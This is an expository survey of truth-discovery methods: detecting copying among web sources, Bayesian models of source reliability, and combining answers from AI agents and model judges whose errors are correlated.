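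Testing each pair of sources separately can also overcount copying. If B copies A and C copies B, then A and C share errors too, so the tests detect three copying relationships where there are two. The same happens when B and C both copy A. The 2010 method first selects the relationships that account for most of the overlap, then retests the others, taking those into account. If copying from B already explains what C has in common with A, the method drops the link between A and C.

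The new method reduced the number of suspected copying pairs among 877 online bookstores from 1,553 to 465. Some stores appeared to copy from as many as 17 others, and some chains of copying had nine links. Dong and colleagues had no record of which bookstores had actually copied, but they could partly check the method on 18 weather websites, using the sites' lists of partners and their page code. Testing each pair separately found 12 of 14 probable relationships, along with 26 false ones. The new method found 11 of the 14, along with three false ones.

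The data did not include two weather suppliers that many of the sites used. When the original is missing, its copiers can appear to copy from each other. An agent that only needs the right answer can often tolerate this mistake, because the copiers' votes are dependent whether they copied each other or the missing original.

### What copy detection gains and costs

On the bookstore data, detecting copying helped more than weighting sources by accuracy. Copy detection alone found the right author list for 83% of the books in the answer key, compared with 71% for voting and 79% for accuracy weights. Combining it with accuracy weights raised this to 87%. Being copied often was not a sign of quality. When Dong and colleagues took a vote among only the ten stores that others copied most, the result was right for 58% of the books.

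The extra accuracy takes more computing time, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of sources. Voting took 0.2 seconds on the bookstore data, while ACCU with copy detection took about three minutes. Separating direct copying from chains of copying took more than four hours, though approximations reduced this to 27 minutes.

*Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) describes a much faster way to test pairs of sources for copying. The method indexes the values that at least two sources share and starts with those most likely to be false. It skips pairs that share no values and stops examining a pair once the evidence is strong enough. On 3,182 bookstores, the index and related shortcuts reduced the time for copy detection from over three hours to eight seconds, and testing only a sample of the data reduced it to four seconds. On a smaller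 set of bookstores, the faster methods found the right author list just as often as the full test.

An agent that reads five pages has only ten pairs to compare, so computing time hardly matters. A bigger problem for copy detection is that the pages answer few of the same questions, which also makes their reliability hard to estimate.

### Copiers that leave few shared errors

Copiers of an accurate source are hard to detect because they have few errors to copy. If two sources are each right 99% of the time, a shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.008 at a copying rate of 0.8. A hundred shared true values multiply those odds by about 2.2.

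Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten sources that list the capitals of US states. Two highly accurate sources share four true values, and the test lowers the probability that they are independent only from 0.80 to 0.79. Another pair also shares four values, but three of them are false, and the probability of independence falls to 0.00004.

Copiers of an accurate source mainly make the agent overconfident while that source is right. When the source makes a mistake, the copiers repeat it, and the agent gives each of them a high weight because of its good record. If most sources are copiers, the agent can also mistake their shared errors for true values, and then the test for copying fails altogether.

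In 2009, Dong and colleagues tested whether a group of sources could exploit this. They started with 25 artificial sources, five of them independent, and added "falsifiers" that all gave the same false value for a chosen question. One falsifier supplied its other values independently, and the rest copied from it. When the copiers took everything from that source, their complete agreement revealed the copying, and even 1,000 falsifiers could not get a single false value accepted.

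But four falsifiers were enough to get one false value accepted when one of them was right on every other question and the other three copied 80% of their values from it and chose the rest at random. The random values made the copiers look more independent. The same kind of group needed more than 700 members to get five false values accepted, because each additional falsehood was another shared error that pointed to copying. The test is therefore a better defence against sources that repeat many falsehoods than against a source with a good record that falsifies a single value.

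### The same reports from two different histories

When an agent has only one question and no past record for its sources, a better algorithm can't solve the problem of detecting copied reports. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that, in general, the reports alone are not enough to distinguish copying from independent confirmation. The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant creates many identities to gain influence. Bara's "epistemic Sybil" is a report that adds no information to those an agent already has.

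The proof compares two histories. Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and two sources, each right 70% of the time, both say yes.

In the first history, the second source copied the first. Its report adds nothing, so the probability of yes is 0.70.

In the second history, each source investigated the question independently. The chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Given that they agree, the probability of yes is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845.

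The agent sees the same two reports in both histories, so any fixed rule gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one. The best compromise is halfway between the two probabilities, which is off by 0.072 either way. Choosing between the answers at random does no better on average. The proof assumes that the agent knows how accurate the sources are, which makes its task easier than usual.

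The shared-error test avoids this limit by comparing the sources' answers to other questions. Exact copies never disagree, but two independent sources with an accuracy of 0.7 disagree on 42% of yes/no questions, so an agent with a long record of answers could distinguish copying from independence. The record is less useful if both sources are nearly always right, or if one source copied only the answer now in dispute.

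Sometimes an agent doesn't need to know which copying history is correct. It can calculate the probability that the claim is true under each history and check whether its decision would change. If a 70% chance is enough to act on, the agent would act at 84.5% too.

### How much dependent reports are worth

Reports that share a source usually carry some additional information, although copied reports can be worthless. For example, two agents may read the same document, and one may catch a detail that the other misread. More readers can correct reading errors, but not errors in the document itself.

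Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if jurors judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) point out that real jurors usually see the same evidence, which may be misleading. They prove that, as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. So if a flight-data feed is right 90% of the time, a thousand websites that rely on it can't raise that to 99%.

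For numerical reports, a simple formula shows how much extra reports are worth. Suppose m reports have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. If each report has a variance of v, the variance of their average is

v × (1 + r(m − 1))/m

The average of k independent reports has a variance of v/k. Setting the two equal shows how many independent reports would be as informative as the m dependent ones:

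k = m/(1 + r(m − 1))

Ten reports are worth ten independent reports if their correlation is 0, about 1.4 (10/7.3) if it is 0.7, and one if it is 1. At a correlation of 0.7, adding more reports can never bring the total above about 1.43 (1/0.7).

Bara shows that the formula is exact when the errors follow a normal distribution and every pair has the same correlation. It is an approximation for other kinds of evidence, including most written claims. The formula also applies only to errors. Two accurate sources will give similar figures because both are close to the truth, but that similarity doesn't count towards r.

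### Thirty-two reports of one memo

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about invented companies and estimated each company's total revenue. Each memo gave one part of the revenue directly, another as a percentage of the first and a third as growth on an earlier quarter, so the model had to do arithmetic. The total implied by each memo's figures differed somewhat from the true revenue, so errors could come from the memo or from the model's reading of it.

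Bara then combined the reports into a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The simplest method treated every report as independent. With one report, the range contained the true figure in 94.0% of 300 cases. With 32 reports of the same memo, it did so in only 26.3%, because the range had narrowed as if there were 32 separate memos while the estimate had barely improved.

To check that the number of reports was not the problem, Bara kept it at 16 and varied the number of memos. The range contained the true revenue in 40.0% of cases with one memo and in 92.7% with 16 memos, one for each report.

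A second method accounted for which reports came from the same memo, but assumed that the model's reading errors were independent. Its ranges contained the true revenue in 85.0% to 94.0% of cases, depending on the number of reports. They were still too narrow because the model tended to misread a memo the same way each time, with a correlation of about 0.72 between its reading errors. Once Bara allowed for this, the ranges contained the true revenue in 94.0% to 95.3% of cases. Bara decided on this correction after seeing the second method fall short, but estimated its size from 100 separate cases.

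These estimates imply an overall correlation of about 0.81 between reports of one memo. By the formula above, 32 reports are worth about 1.2 independent ones, compared with about 2.8 if the reading errors had been independent. An agent that gives the same page to many copies of a model therefore gains very little from their agreement. These numbers come from one small model and one kind of task. A model that made no arithmetic errors would gain nothing from rereading a memo, since only the memo's own error would remain.

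### Similar wording and shared origins

One possible shortcut is to merge reports that look alike. Bara tested a filter that groups reports by how similar the explanations for their estimates are. Each test used four reports, which came either from one memo or from four. Bara replaced the model's explanations with stock text, in either similar or different wording, and left the estimates unchanged.

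Changing the wording altered the number of groups by 1.425 on average. Going from one memo to four altered it by 0.040, which was indistinguishable from zero. Adjusting the filter did not help, because at every setting it either merged at least 84.6% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo.

The filter failed to detect shared memos largely because the experiment gave it no real clue to where a report came from. The stock text contained nothing specific to any memo. Ordinary text may contain better clues, such as the distinctive phrases that copied news stories share. The experiment still shows that rewording can defeat this kind of filter, and a language model can reword a report easily.

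### What provenance records can certify

Provenance records can contain information missing from the reports. If a record shows that a sub-agent based its report only on reports the main agent has already counted, the new report may deserve no extra weight. If two summaries come from the same document, the main agent can treat them as dependent even when their wording differs.

Agents are well placed to keep such records of their own work. Bara points out that an agent system creates much of the dependence itself, by sending one document to several sub-agents or passing one sub-agent's output to another. The system can record each of these steps, but it usually can't see how a website's publisher obtained its data.

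Reports with separate recorded origins can still be dependent. Two datasets may sample the same population, two sensors may suffer from the same interference, and two articles may rely on a source that neither mentions. Knowing that reports share an origin is also not enough to determine how much to discount them. In the memo experiment, the second method was overconfident even though it had a complete record of which memo each report came from.

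Records of where a claim came from can be false. If an agent gives more weight to independent sources, a copier has a reason to hide where its data came from, and a group of sources can invent separate origins for the same claim. Even a genuine record doesn't show that the original claim was true.

Language models complicate this further because they bring in knowledge from training. A sub-agent asked only to summarise a page may change a date that conflicts with that knowledge. The summary then contains information that didn't come from the page, and the record will not show this unless it lists the model as a source. The new date may be right, or it may be an error that every copy of the model would make.

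Some sources have good reasons to keep their origins private. A journalist may want to show that two reports came from different people without naming either. Bara suggests that cryptography could let someone prove that two reports have no recorded origin in common without revealing the origins. Giving sources a reason to report their origins honestly is still an open problem.

When an agent can't tell whether its sources are independent, it can combine their evidence cautiously. Engineers can merge sensor readings with a method called covariance intersection, which avoids overconfidence however the readings are correlated. If two readings are equally precise, the combined estimate is no more precise than either one. The method therefore wastes information when the readings are independent.

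A cautious agent should apply the same standard to both sides of a dispute. In the flight example, it could count only the most accurate source for each time. The scores would then be 90 for 14:10 and 18.6 for 15:40, which gives 14:10 a probability of 0.77. That is well below the 0.992 it would have if the agent knew that only the 15:40 sources had copied, but 14:10 is still more likely.

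## Inferring reliability from what a source claims

Truth discovery and copy detection use sources' answers to many questions. An agent that sees only one claim from a source has no such record, but the claim itself is some evidence about the source. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives the example of a reader who sees a distant acquaintance claim online that vaccines cause autism. The reader has reason to trust the acquaintance less. If she had thought the acquaintance reliable, she also has reason to find the claim a little more probable.

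### The Bovens–Hartmann model

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, describe a simple model of this double update. A source is either reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case its report has nothing to do with the facts. The agent doesn't know which kind of source it has met, so it needs three numbers:

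- h, the probability of the claim before the report
- r, the agent's trust, meaning the probability that the source is reliable
- a, the probability that an unreliable source would make this claim, whether or not it is true

Real sources seldom answer at random, but Merdes and colleagues defend assuming that unreliable ones do, as a way to represent an agent that knows nothing about how an unfamiliar source goes wrong.

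Suppose an unfamiliar website lists tomorrow's ferry as cancelled. The operator cancels 1% of sailings, the agent's trust in the site is 0.7, and an unreliable site would list 10% of sailings as cancelled regardless of the facts. The listing can come about in three ways:

| Ferry | Website | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | Reliable | 0.01 × 0.7 | 0.0070 |
| Cancelled | Unreliable | 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.0003 |
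| Running | Unreliable | 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.0297 |

These add up to 0.037. The ferry is cancelled in the first two rows, so the probability of a cancellation is now 0.0073/0.037, or 0.20. The site is reliable only in the first row, so trust falls to 0.0070/0.037, or 0.19. In general:

belief in the claim = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

trust in the source = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Trust in a source falls when a reliable source would be less likely to make the claim (h) than an unreliable one (a). Suppose a reliable site lists a ferry as cancelled only when it is, which happens 1% of the time, while an unreliable site lists it as cancelled 10% of the time. Seeing the ferry listed as cancelled then lowers trust in the site, because an unreliable site is more likely to show that listing.

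Now a second, independent website also lists the ferry as cancelled. Each site would list a cancellation with probability 0.73 if the ferry is cancelled (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) and 0.03 if it is running. Squaring these and weighting them by the prior gives 0.00533 for a cancelled ferry and 0.00089 for a running one, so the probability of a cancellation rises to 0.86. Trust in each site rises to 0.82, higher than it was before either report.

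Checking the first site again adds nothing if the page shows the same text on every visit, as web pages usually do. If an unreliable site instead made a fresh random choice each time, a second "cancelled" from it would raise belief to 0.70, because a random source would probably have changed its answer. In this model, repeated reports from one source can be stronger evidence than reports from two sources if the agent starts with little trust in them. Claveau (2013) found in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that the usual preference for varied sources returns if unreliable sources have a systematic bias instead of answering at random.

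### Agreement on an unlikely claim

In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that even unreliable witnesses can be convincing when they independently tell the same story. He reasoned that a false witness could tell any of a very large number of stories, so independent false witnesses would hardly ever tell the same one (*Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

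*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a case with ten suspects and witnesses who are as likely to be liars as truth-tellers. Suppose each suspect is equally likely to be guilty and a liar names an innocent suspect at random. If Smith is guilty, a witness names him with probability 1/2. If he is innocent, the probability is 1/2 × 1/9, or 1/18. Each witness who names Smith therefore multiplies the odds of his guilt by 9. One witness raises the probability from 10% to 50%, two raise it to 90% and three to 99%. With only two suspects, the witnesses' testimony would not change the odds, because a liar would always name the innocent one.

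Agreement between sources is more striking when their claims are more specific. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) compares two witnesses who both say Steve committed a robbery with two who both say that Steve, Martin or David did. Both pairs agree completely, but two mistaken witnesses are less likely to agree on one name than on a list of three.

After matching reports, a claim that was initially less probable can be more credible than one that was initially more probable. Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers, and each source has a 0.7 probability of being reliable and otherwise picks an answer at random. One report gives its answer a probability of 0.73, and a second, matching report raises this to 0.985. With a hundred equally likely answers, the figures are 0.70 and 0.998. Bovens and Hartmann's *Testimony* (2003) calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true"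 reasoning.

The effect depends on false agreement being rare. In the ferry example, the claim also had a prior of 1%, but unreliable sites made it 10% of the time, and two reports raised its probability only to 0.86. Many real mistakes are also widely shared. People who are wrong about Australia's capital usually say Sydney, so an agent that treated Sydney as one of a hundred equally likely errors would give far too much weight to two sources agreeing on it.

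Agreement also can't make a claim more probable if none of the sources has any credibility alone. Olsson proved this for witnesses whose reports are independent given the truth. The philosopher Laurence BonJour had argued in 1985 that independent witnesses who agree could be convincing even then. But if a report is just as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, its likelihood ratio is 1, so any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged. The agent needs some reason to think that each source is better than useless and that the sources are independent.

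### Liars that choose their claim

An unreliable source may have a motive. Suppose a coach company that competes with the ferry runs websites that always list it as cancelled. The probability a is then 1 instead of 0.1, and the same reports are worth much less:

| | Unreliable site lists 10% of ferries as cancelled | Unreliable site lists every ferry as cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after one report | 0.20 | 0.03 |
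| Trust after one report | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Belief after two reports | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Trust after two reports | 0.82 | 0.07 |

The right-hand column still assumes that each site's reliability is independent of the other's. On that assumption, it takes four reports to raise the probability of a cancellation above one half. If the two sites have the same owner, they are reliable or unreliable together, and the second report adds nothing to the first.

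The same change makes the testimony against Smith worthless. If every liar wants to frame Smith, a witness names him with probability 1/2 whether he is guilty or innocent, so the probability that he is guilty stays at 10% however many witnesses name him. An agent should therefore ask who would gain if people believed a claim, because a specific and surprising claim is good evidence only when false sources would have been unlikely to choose it.

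### Entrenched beliefs and true surprises

An agent that trusts sources less when they contradict its beliefs can keep a false belief, because it will discount the sources that could correct it and give more weight to those that share its mistake.

In a model that Olsson published in 2011, a source's reliability can be anything from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), and the agent assigns a probability to each possible value. In the usual application, the agent updates its belief in the claim and its trust in the source after each report, then uses both new figures as the starting point for the next one.

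Suppose the agent gives a true claim a probability of 1%, and a sensor reports the claim three times. For the sensor's reliability, the table uses the starting distribution from the simulations by Merdes and colleagues, Beta(2, 1), which has a mean of 0.67.

| Reports so far | Expected reliability, updated one report at a time | Belief, updated one report at a time | Belief, recomputed from all reports |
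|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.4% | 3.9% |

By the third report, the agent expects the sensor to be wrong more often than right, so it counts a report of the claim as evidence against the claim. From then on, each time the sensor repeats the claim, which is true, the agent believes it less.

The method in the last column avoids this reversal by keeping all the reports and recalculating from the original prior and trust each time. The step-by-step method goes wrong because it treats belief and trust as independent after every report. The reports link them, because if the claim is true, the sensor is probably good. The step-by-step method's results also depend on the order of the reports. Merdes and colleagues regard full recalculation as the correct Bayesian method but doubt that people could remember every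 report, although software can store them easily.

Recalculation leaves a deeper problem, the same mirror-image ambiguity that affects truth discovery. If the sensor reported the claim in 80% of a very long series of readings, it could be right 80% of the time or wrong 80% of the time. Only the starting distribution favours the first explanation, by 4 to 1, so belief in the claim would stay at about 4% however many readings followed. Merdes and colleagues make the general point that with a single source, the influence of the agent's initial trust never disappears.

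Simulations by Merdes and colleagues suggest that an agent gains little by adjusting its trust in a source based on what the source claims. In each run, an agent received ten reports about one claim from one source, whose accuracy varied from 0 to 100% across runs. Merdes and colleagues compared agents that adjusted their trust after every report with one that kept it at 0.66.

When the agents started out 50% confident in a claim, they were all about equally accurate. None recognised a source that always lied, because its reports were consistent and the agents had started by trusting it slightly. Merdes and colleagues then told the agents how often claims of that kind were true. This helped the Olsson agent estimate reliability, but the agent virtually ignored the reports when such claims were almost always true or almost always false. In those cases, it did worse than the agent with fixed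 trust if the sources were highly reliable.

The objection is therefore sound against an agent that keeps grading one source by its own opinions. It is weaker when several independent sources report the same surprise. If the agent had started with a 0.1% chance that the ferry was cancelled, instead of 1%, two reports would have raised it to 37% and three to 94%. A few reports can correct even a badly mistaken prior, provided that the agent judges each new source separately and does not mark it down in advance for agreeing with one it already distrusts.

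Doubting a single surprising report is also correct on average. In the ferry example, 80% of such listings are false. But an agent would be wrong to treat the 20% chance that the listing is true as zero and stop looking, since a missed cancellation could ruin the traveller's trip.

The prior may also be wrong, for instance when the world has changed since a language model's training. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can measure a source's reliability without a record of its past claims to compare with what happened.

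### Likelihoods from a language model, arithmetic from code

These models need numbers that nobody has measured, such as how often an unreliable site would make a particular claim. A language model can estimate them from general knowledge, and ordinary code can do the arithmetic. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, divided the work this way in a system that answers questions from evidence an agent has already collected:

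1. The system sets a prior for the possible answers. It uses recent data where they exist, such as a share's past prices. Otherwise it asks the model for a base rate without showing it any evidence, or starts from a neutral prior.
2. The model reads one piece of evidence at a time. It describes what that item implies about each answer and names the report or dataset behind it.
3. Code converts the descriptions into likelihoods with fixed rules. On questions where several options can be true, for example, strong support means that the evidence is 5.7 times as probable if the option is true (0.85/0.15).
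4. Code combines the prior and the likelihoods. It then removes each item in turn to show how much that item changed the result.

The model receives neither the other evidence nor the running total, so it can't adjust its reading of one page to fit the rest. To avoid overcounting, the system keeps only one item when several have the same underlying source. It also queries the model about each item up to ten times and weakens the likelihood if the answers vary.

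Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single prompt that contained the same evidence and asked for a forecast. On 347 forecasting and research questions, LEAP improved the accuracy of all five models they tested, by 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, on 60 of the questions with one small model, GPT-5.4-mini.

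| Method | Tokens (units of text) per question | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 5,733 | 0.184 |
| Single prompt with LEAP's prior, average of two answers | 11,753 | 0.147 |
| LEAP without repeated queries | 5,869 | 0.122 |
| Full LEAP | 11,508 | 0.088 |

LEAP without repeated queries used about as much text as the single prompt, so the improvement didn't depend on using more text. When shared sources weren't grouped, the full system's error rose from 0.088 to 0.158, as expected if counting one report several times causes overconfidence. Without the prior, the error rose to 0.213, higher than the single prompt's. Sixty questions are too few to estimate these differences precisely.

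The grouping works only if the model can tell where an item came from. Bara proved that the text of the reports does not always reveal this, so the model can still count copies as separate evidence when their common origin isn't visible.

Another of LEAP's safeguards could reject surprising but true claims. When the prior comes from past data, the system discards any item whose value lies more than four standard deviations from the prior's mean. In one test on the next daily high of Apple's shares, the prior had a mean of $250.74 and a standard deviation of $7.52. The rule correctly removed an analyst's $190 price target that the model had mistaken for a current price, but it would also have removed an accurate report that the shares had fallen 13% overnight.

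The Bovens–Hartmann model suggests a gentler rule, which Chen and colleagues did not test. Code could keep the surprising item but allow for a substantial chance that its source is unreliable. A single stray value would then barely change the forecast, while several independent reports of a crash could still overturn it.

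## Truth discovery tested on disagreeing AI agents

An agent's sources may be other AI agents, for example when it sends one question to several sub-agents and gets different answers. Sub-agents often run on the same model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested whether truth discovery still works on such sources.

### Thirteen agents on five base models

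The test used 13 agents, which were different ways of running five base models. Some agents answered directly, and two gave the majority answer from five attempts. Three answered as a persona, such as an expert or a sceptic, and two looked up documents before answering.

| Base model | Number of agents | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 43–49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 76–83% |
| Mistral, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 | 1 each | 61–63% |

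The largest group was also the weakest, which turned out to matter a great deal.

The agents answered multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks: 160 each from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), SciQ (school science) and ARC-Challenge (harder school science), and 100 from TruthfulQA, whose wrong options include popular misconceptions. Berti-Equille compared majority voting and 18 other methods, including Dawid–Skene, TruthFinder and ACCU, splitting each question set into random halves 40 times. Methods with a setting to tune could use the correct answers in the first half, and all methods were scored on the second half.

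### Dividing each vote by the size of its group

Berti-Equille's own method, BP-TD, adds one step to the one-parameter Dawid–Skene model. It divides each agent's log-odds weight by the number of agents in its dependence group, so the six Llama agents together count as about one vote. The method can find the groups in three ways:

- **Provenance:** agents with the same base model form a group.
- **Raw agreement:** an agent's group consists of the agents that give the same answers as it does more often than a set threshold, whether or not those answers are right.
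- **Shared errors:** agents form a group if they agree on answers that the current estimates mark as false, as in the copy-detection test.

The first pass is a weighted vote. Every agent starts with the same estimated reliability, so every agent has the same positive log-odds weight, c. An agent in a group of k members adds c/k to the score of its answer, so the answer with the largest sum of 1/k wins. If every agent is in its own group, this is a majority vote.

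Suppose the six Llama agents and Gemma answer B, while the four Qwen agents, Mistral and Phi answer A. A majority vote picks B by seven votes to six. If the agents are grouped by provenance and each group shares one vote, A wins by three votes (4 × 1/4 + 1 + 1) to two (6 × 1/6 + 1).

Later passes re-estimate each agent's reliability, but this hardly changed the answers. With groups based on provenance, BP-TD scored 0.717 on MMLU after the first pass and 0.716 after the last. The extra passes are mainly useful for ranking the agents.

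### Results on the four benchmarks

The table shows the share of questions that each method answered correctly. A label is a known correct answer.

| Method | MMLU | SciQ | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.624 | 0.969 | 0.650 | 0.847 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.500 | 0.969 | 0.551 | 0.840 |
| ACCU | 0.530 | 0.969 | 0.562 | 0.850 |
| BP-TD, groups from provenance | 0.716 | 0.976 | 0.586 | 0.879 |
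| Best single agent, chosen with labels | 0.823 | 0.976 | 0.801 | 0.905 |

On MMLU, BP-TD beat majority voting by nine percentage points without labels. Grouping by raw agreement did equally well, because at a fixed threshold its groups matched the five base models exactly. Tuning the threshold with labels raised the score to 0.751. An older method that models correlations between sources reached 0.743, which is too close to say which is better.

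MMLU was the only benchmark where any method for combining answers significantly outperformed majority voting. Nearly every agent was right on SciQ, which left little to correct, and the gain on ARC-Challenge could be due to chance. BP-TD scored below majority voting on TruthfulQA, though this could also be due to chance.

The gain was smaller on a larger sample of 10,000 MMLU questions, where BP-TD scored 0.707 and majority voting scored 0.674, a difference of about 320 correct answers.

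### Why Dawid–Skene ranked the agents backwards

Dawid–Skene did worse than majority voting on MMLU because it treated the Llama agents' agreement as evidence of accuracy. Its answer matched the most common Llama answer on 98.8% of the questions, and that answer was right only 47% of the time.

Berti-Equille also compared each method's ranking of the agents with their true ranking, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Dawid–Skene scored −0.62 because it placed the weak Llama agents first. BP-TD with groups based on raw agreement scored +0.94. On SciQ and TruthfulQA, the reliability estimates varied too much between splits to give a usable ranking.

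The method failed because the agents' errors were dependent, not because of a bug in the code. With 13 simulated agents that erred independently and had accuracies from 0.30 to 0.92, the same Dawid–Skene code got 99.2% of questions right, compared with 97.8% for majority voting.

Looking for shared errors is circular when the dependent group has most of the votes, because the group's errors are then taken as true values, as with copied websites. To test this, Berti-Equille added simulated agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each ARC-Challenge question. Once these agents formed a majority, grouping by shared errors scored about 0.46. Grouping by provenance stayed near 0.86 when the added agents were recorded as sharing a base model. When the agents hid their origin, grouping by raw agreement still scored about 0.72.

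The same circularity may explain why ACCU did so badly on MMLU, because its copy detection also uses the current estimates to identify errors.

### When discounting a group hurts

Discounting the largest group helps only if that group is weaker than the others. Berti-Equille checked this on 2,852 smaller pools, 713 for each benchmark. Some were random selections from the 13 agents, and in the others the four strong Qwen agents formed the largest group.

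In random pools where the largest group was not the most accurate, BP-TD with groups based on provenance beat majority voting 98% of the time on MMLU, with a median gain of ten percentage points, and 87% of the time on ARC-Challenge. When the largest group was the most accurate, it lost to majority voting in 84% of random MMLU pools, with a median loss of three points, and in 87% of constructed MMLU pools, with a median loss of five. On TruthfulQA, it lost in most pools of either kind.

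Adding near-copies of the best agent had a similar effect. With ten near-copies in the full pool, majority voting's accuracy on MMLU rose from 0.612 to 0.808. BP-TD stayed at about 0.71 because it treated all the copies as part of one group.

An agent therefore needs to know whether its largest group is strong or weak, and Berti-Equille found no way to tell without labels. One measure was how often the largest group's most common answer matched the other agents' most common answer. Another was how often BP-TD overruled the majority. Across all the pools, neither was much better than chance at separating the cases where discounting helped from those where it hurt. This is not surprising, because a large group can agree internally and disagree with everyone else whether it is right or wrong.

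### Shared errors among stronger models

All of these agents ran on models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, and chose from a fixed list of options. The models had probably seen some of the questions in training. Most of the evidence suggests that larger models would not make more varied mistakes, even if they came from different companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random picks would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

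Two later papers measured how strongly errors correlate between models that act as judges. The earlier formula for dependent reports converts this correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and chose the better of two responses in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026).

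| Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three strongest judges were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

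Even unanimous agreement can be misleading. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people, so some of these errors may reflect ambiguous sentences. But on a task with clearer answers, the nine judges were also equivalent to only about two independent votes.

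Models also share errors outside multiple-choice questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined numerical estimates by 15 small models. Single estimates from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59, so combining any number of models would be equivalent to combining at most about 1.7 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of that correlation may come from surprising events that any forecaster would get wrong.

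Shared evidence can also cause shared errors. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models used retrieved evidence to decide how to settle prediction markets. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. The usual cause was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading evidence.

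### Whether model families are the right groups

Model family doesn't reliably predict which models share errors. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from two families. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

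Families mattered more in *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between models' results was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Giving each family one vote, weighted by the family's accuracy, raised accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on one benchmark and 0.25 on another, compared with weighting each model's vote by its own accuracy. It lowered accuracy by 0.60 points on TextVQA, where the largest family was especially good at reading text in images. Berti-Equille found the same pattern.

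Bugaud avoided the loss with a milder discount, dividing each model's weight by its family's size to the power 0.4. Five equally weighted models from one family then count as about 2.6 votes, instead of one or five. The method also gave more weight to families with an accurate member. It improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, but by at most 0.31 points, and it needed labels to measure the models' accuracy.

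Discounting by family also requires knowing which model produced each answer. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a way to identify a model's family from its outputs, but the method was right for only 59.5% of the models that had a relative in the collection.

### Other ways to combine dependent models

Dawid–Skene can work on language models if the pool of models is suitable. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) applied the one-parameter version to nine small models and 1,560 questions. Without labels, it was right on 72.3% of questions, compared with 63.0% for majority voting. The same kind of weighted vote scored 73.0% with weights learned from labels, so weights based on agreement alone were nearly as good.

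When two of these models were wrong, they also gave the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance (about 43% of the time instead of 32%). The results probably differ because the two studies pooled different models. Rozza and colleagues used nine separately trained models, and the largest family included the strongest model. Berti-Equille's pool contained six versions of a single weak model.

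The method's result still depended on the starting reliability. With a value of 0.6, it reached the good result, but with 0.3 it settled on a solution that was right less than 10% of the time. The bad solution fitted the answers better, so a good fit did not guarantee accuracy. A version that used eight sampled answers per model was also far too confident, averaging 99.1% confidence while getting 76.9% of questions right. An agent could use this method to choose an answer, but not to decide whether the answer needs checking.

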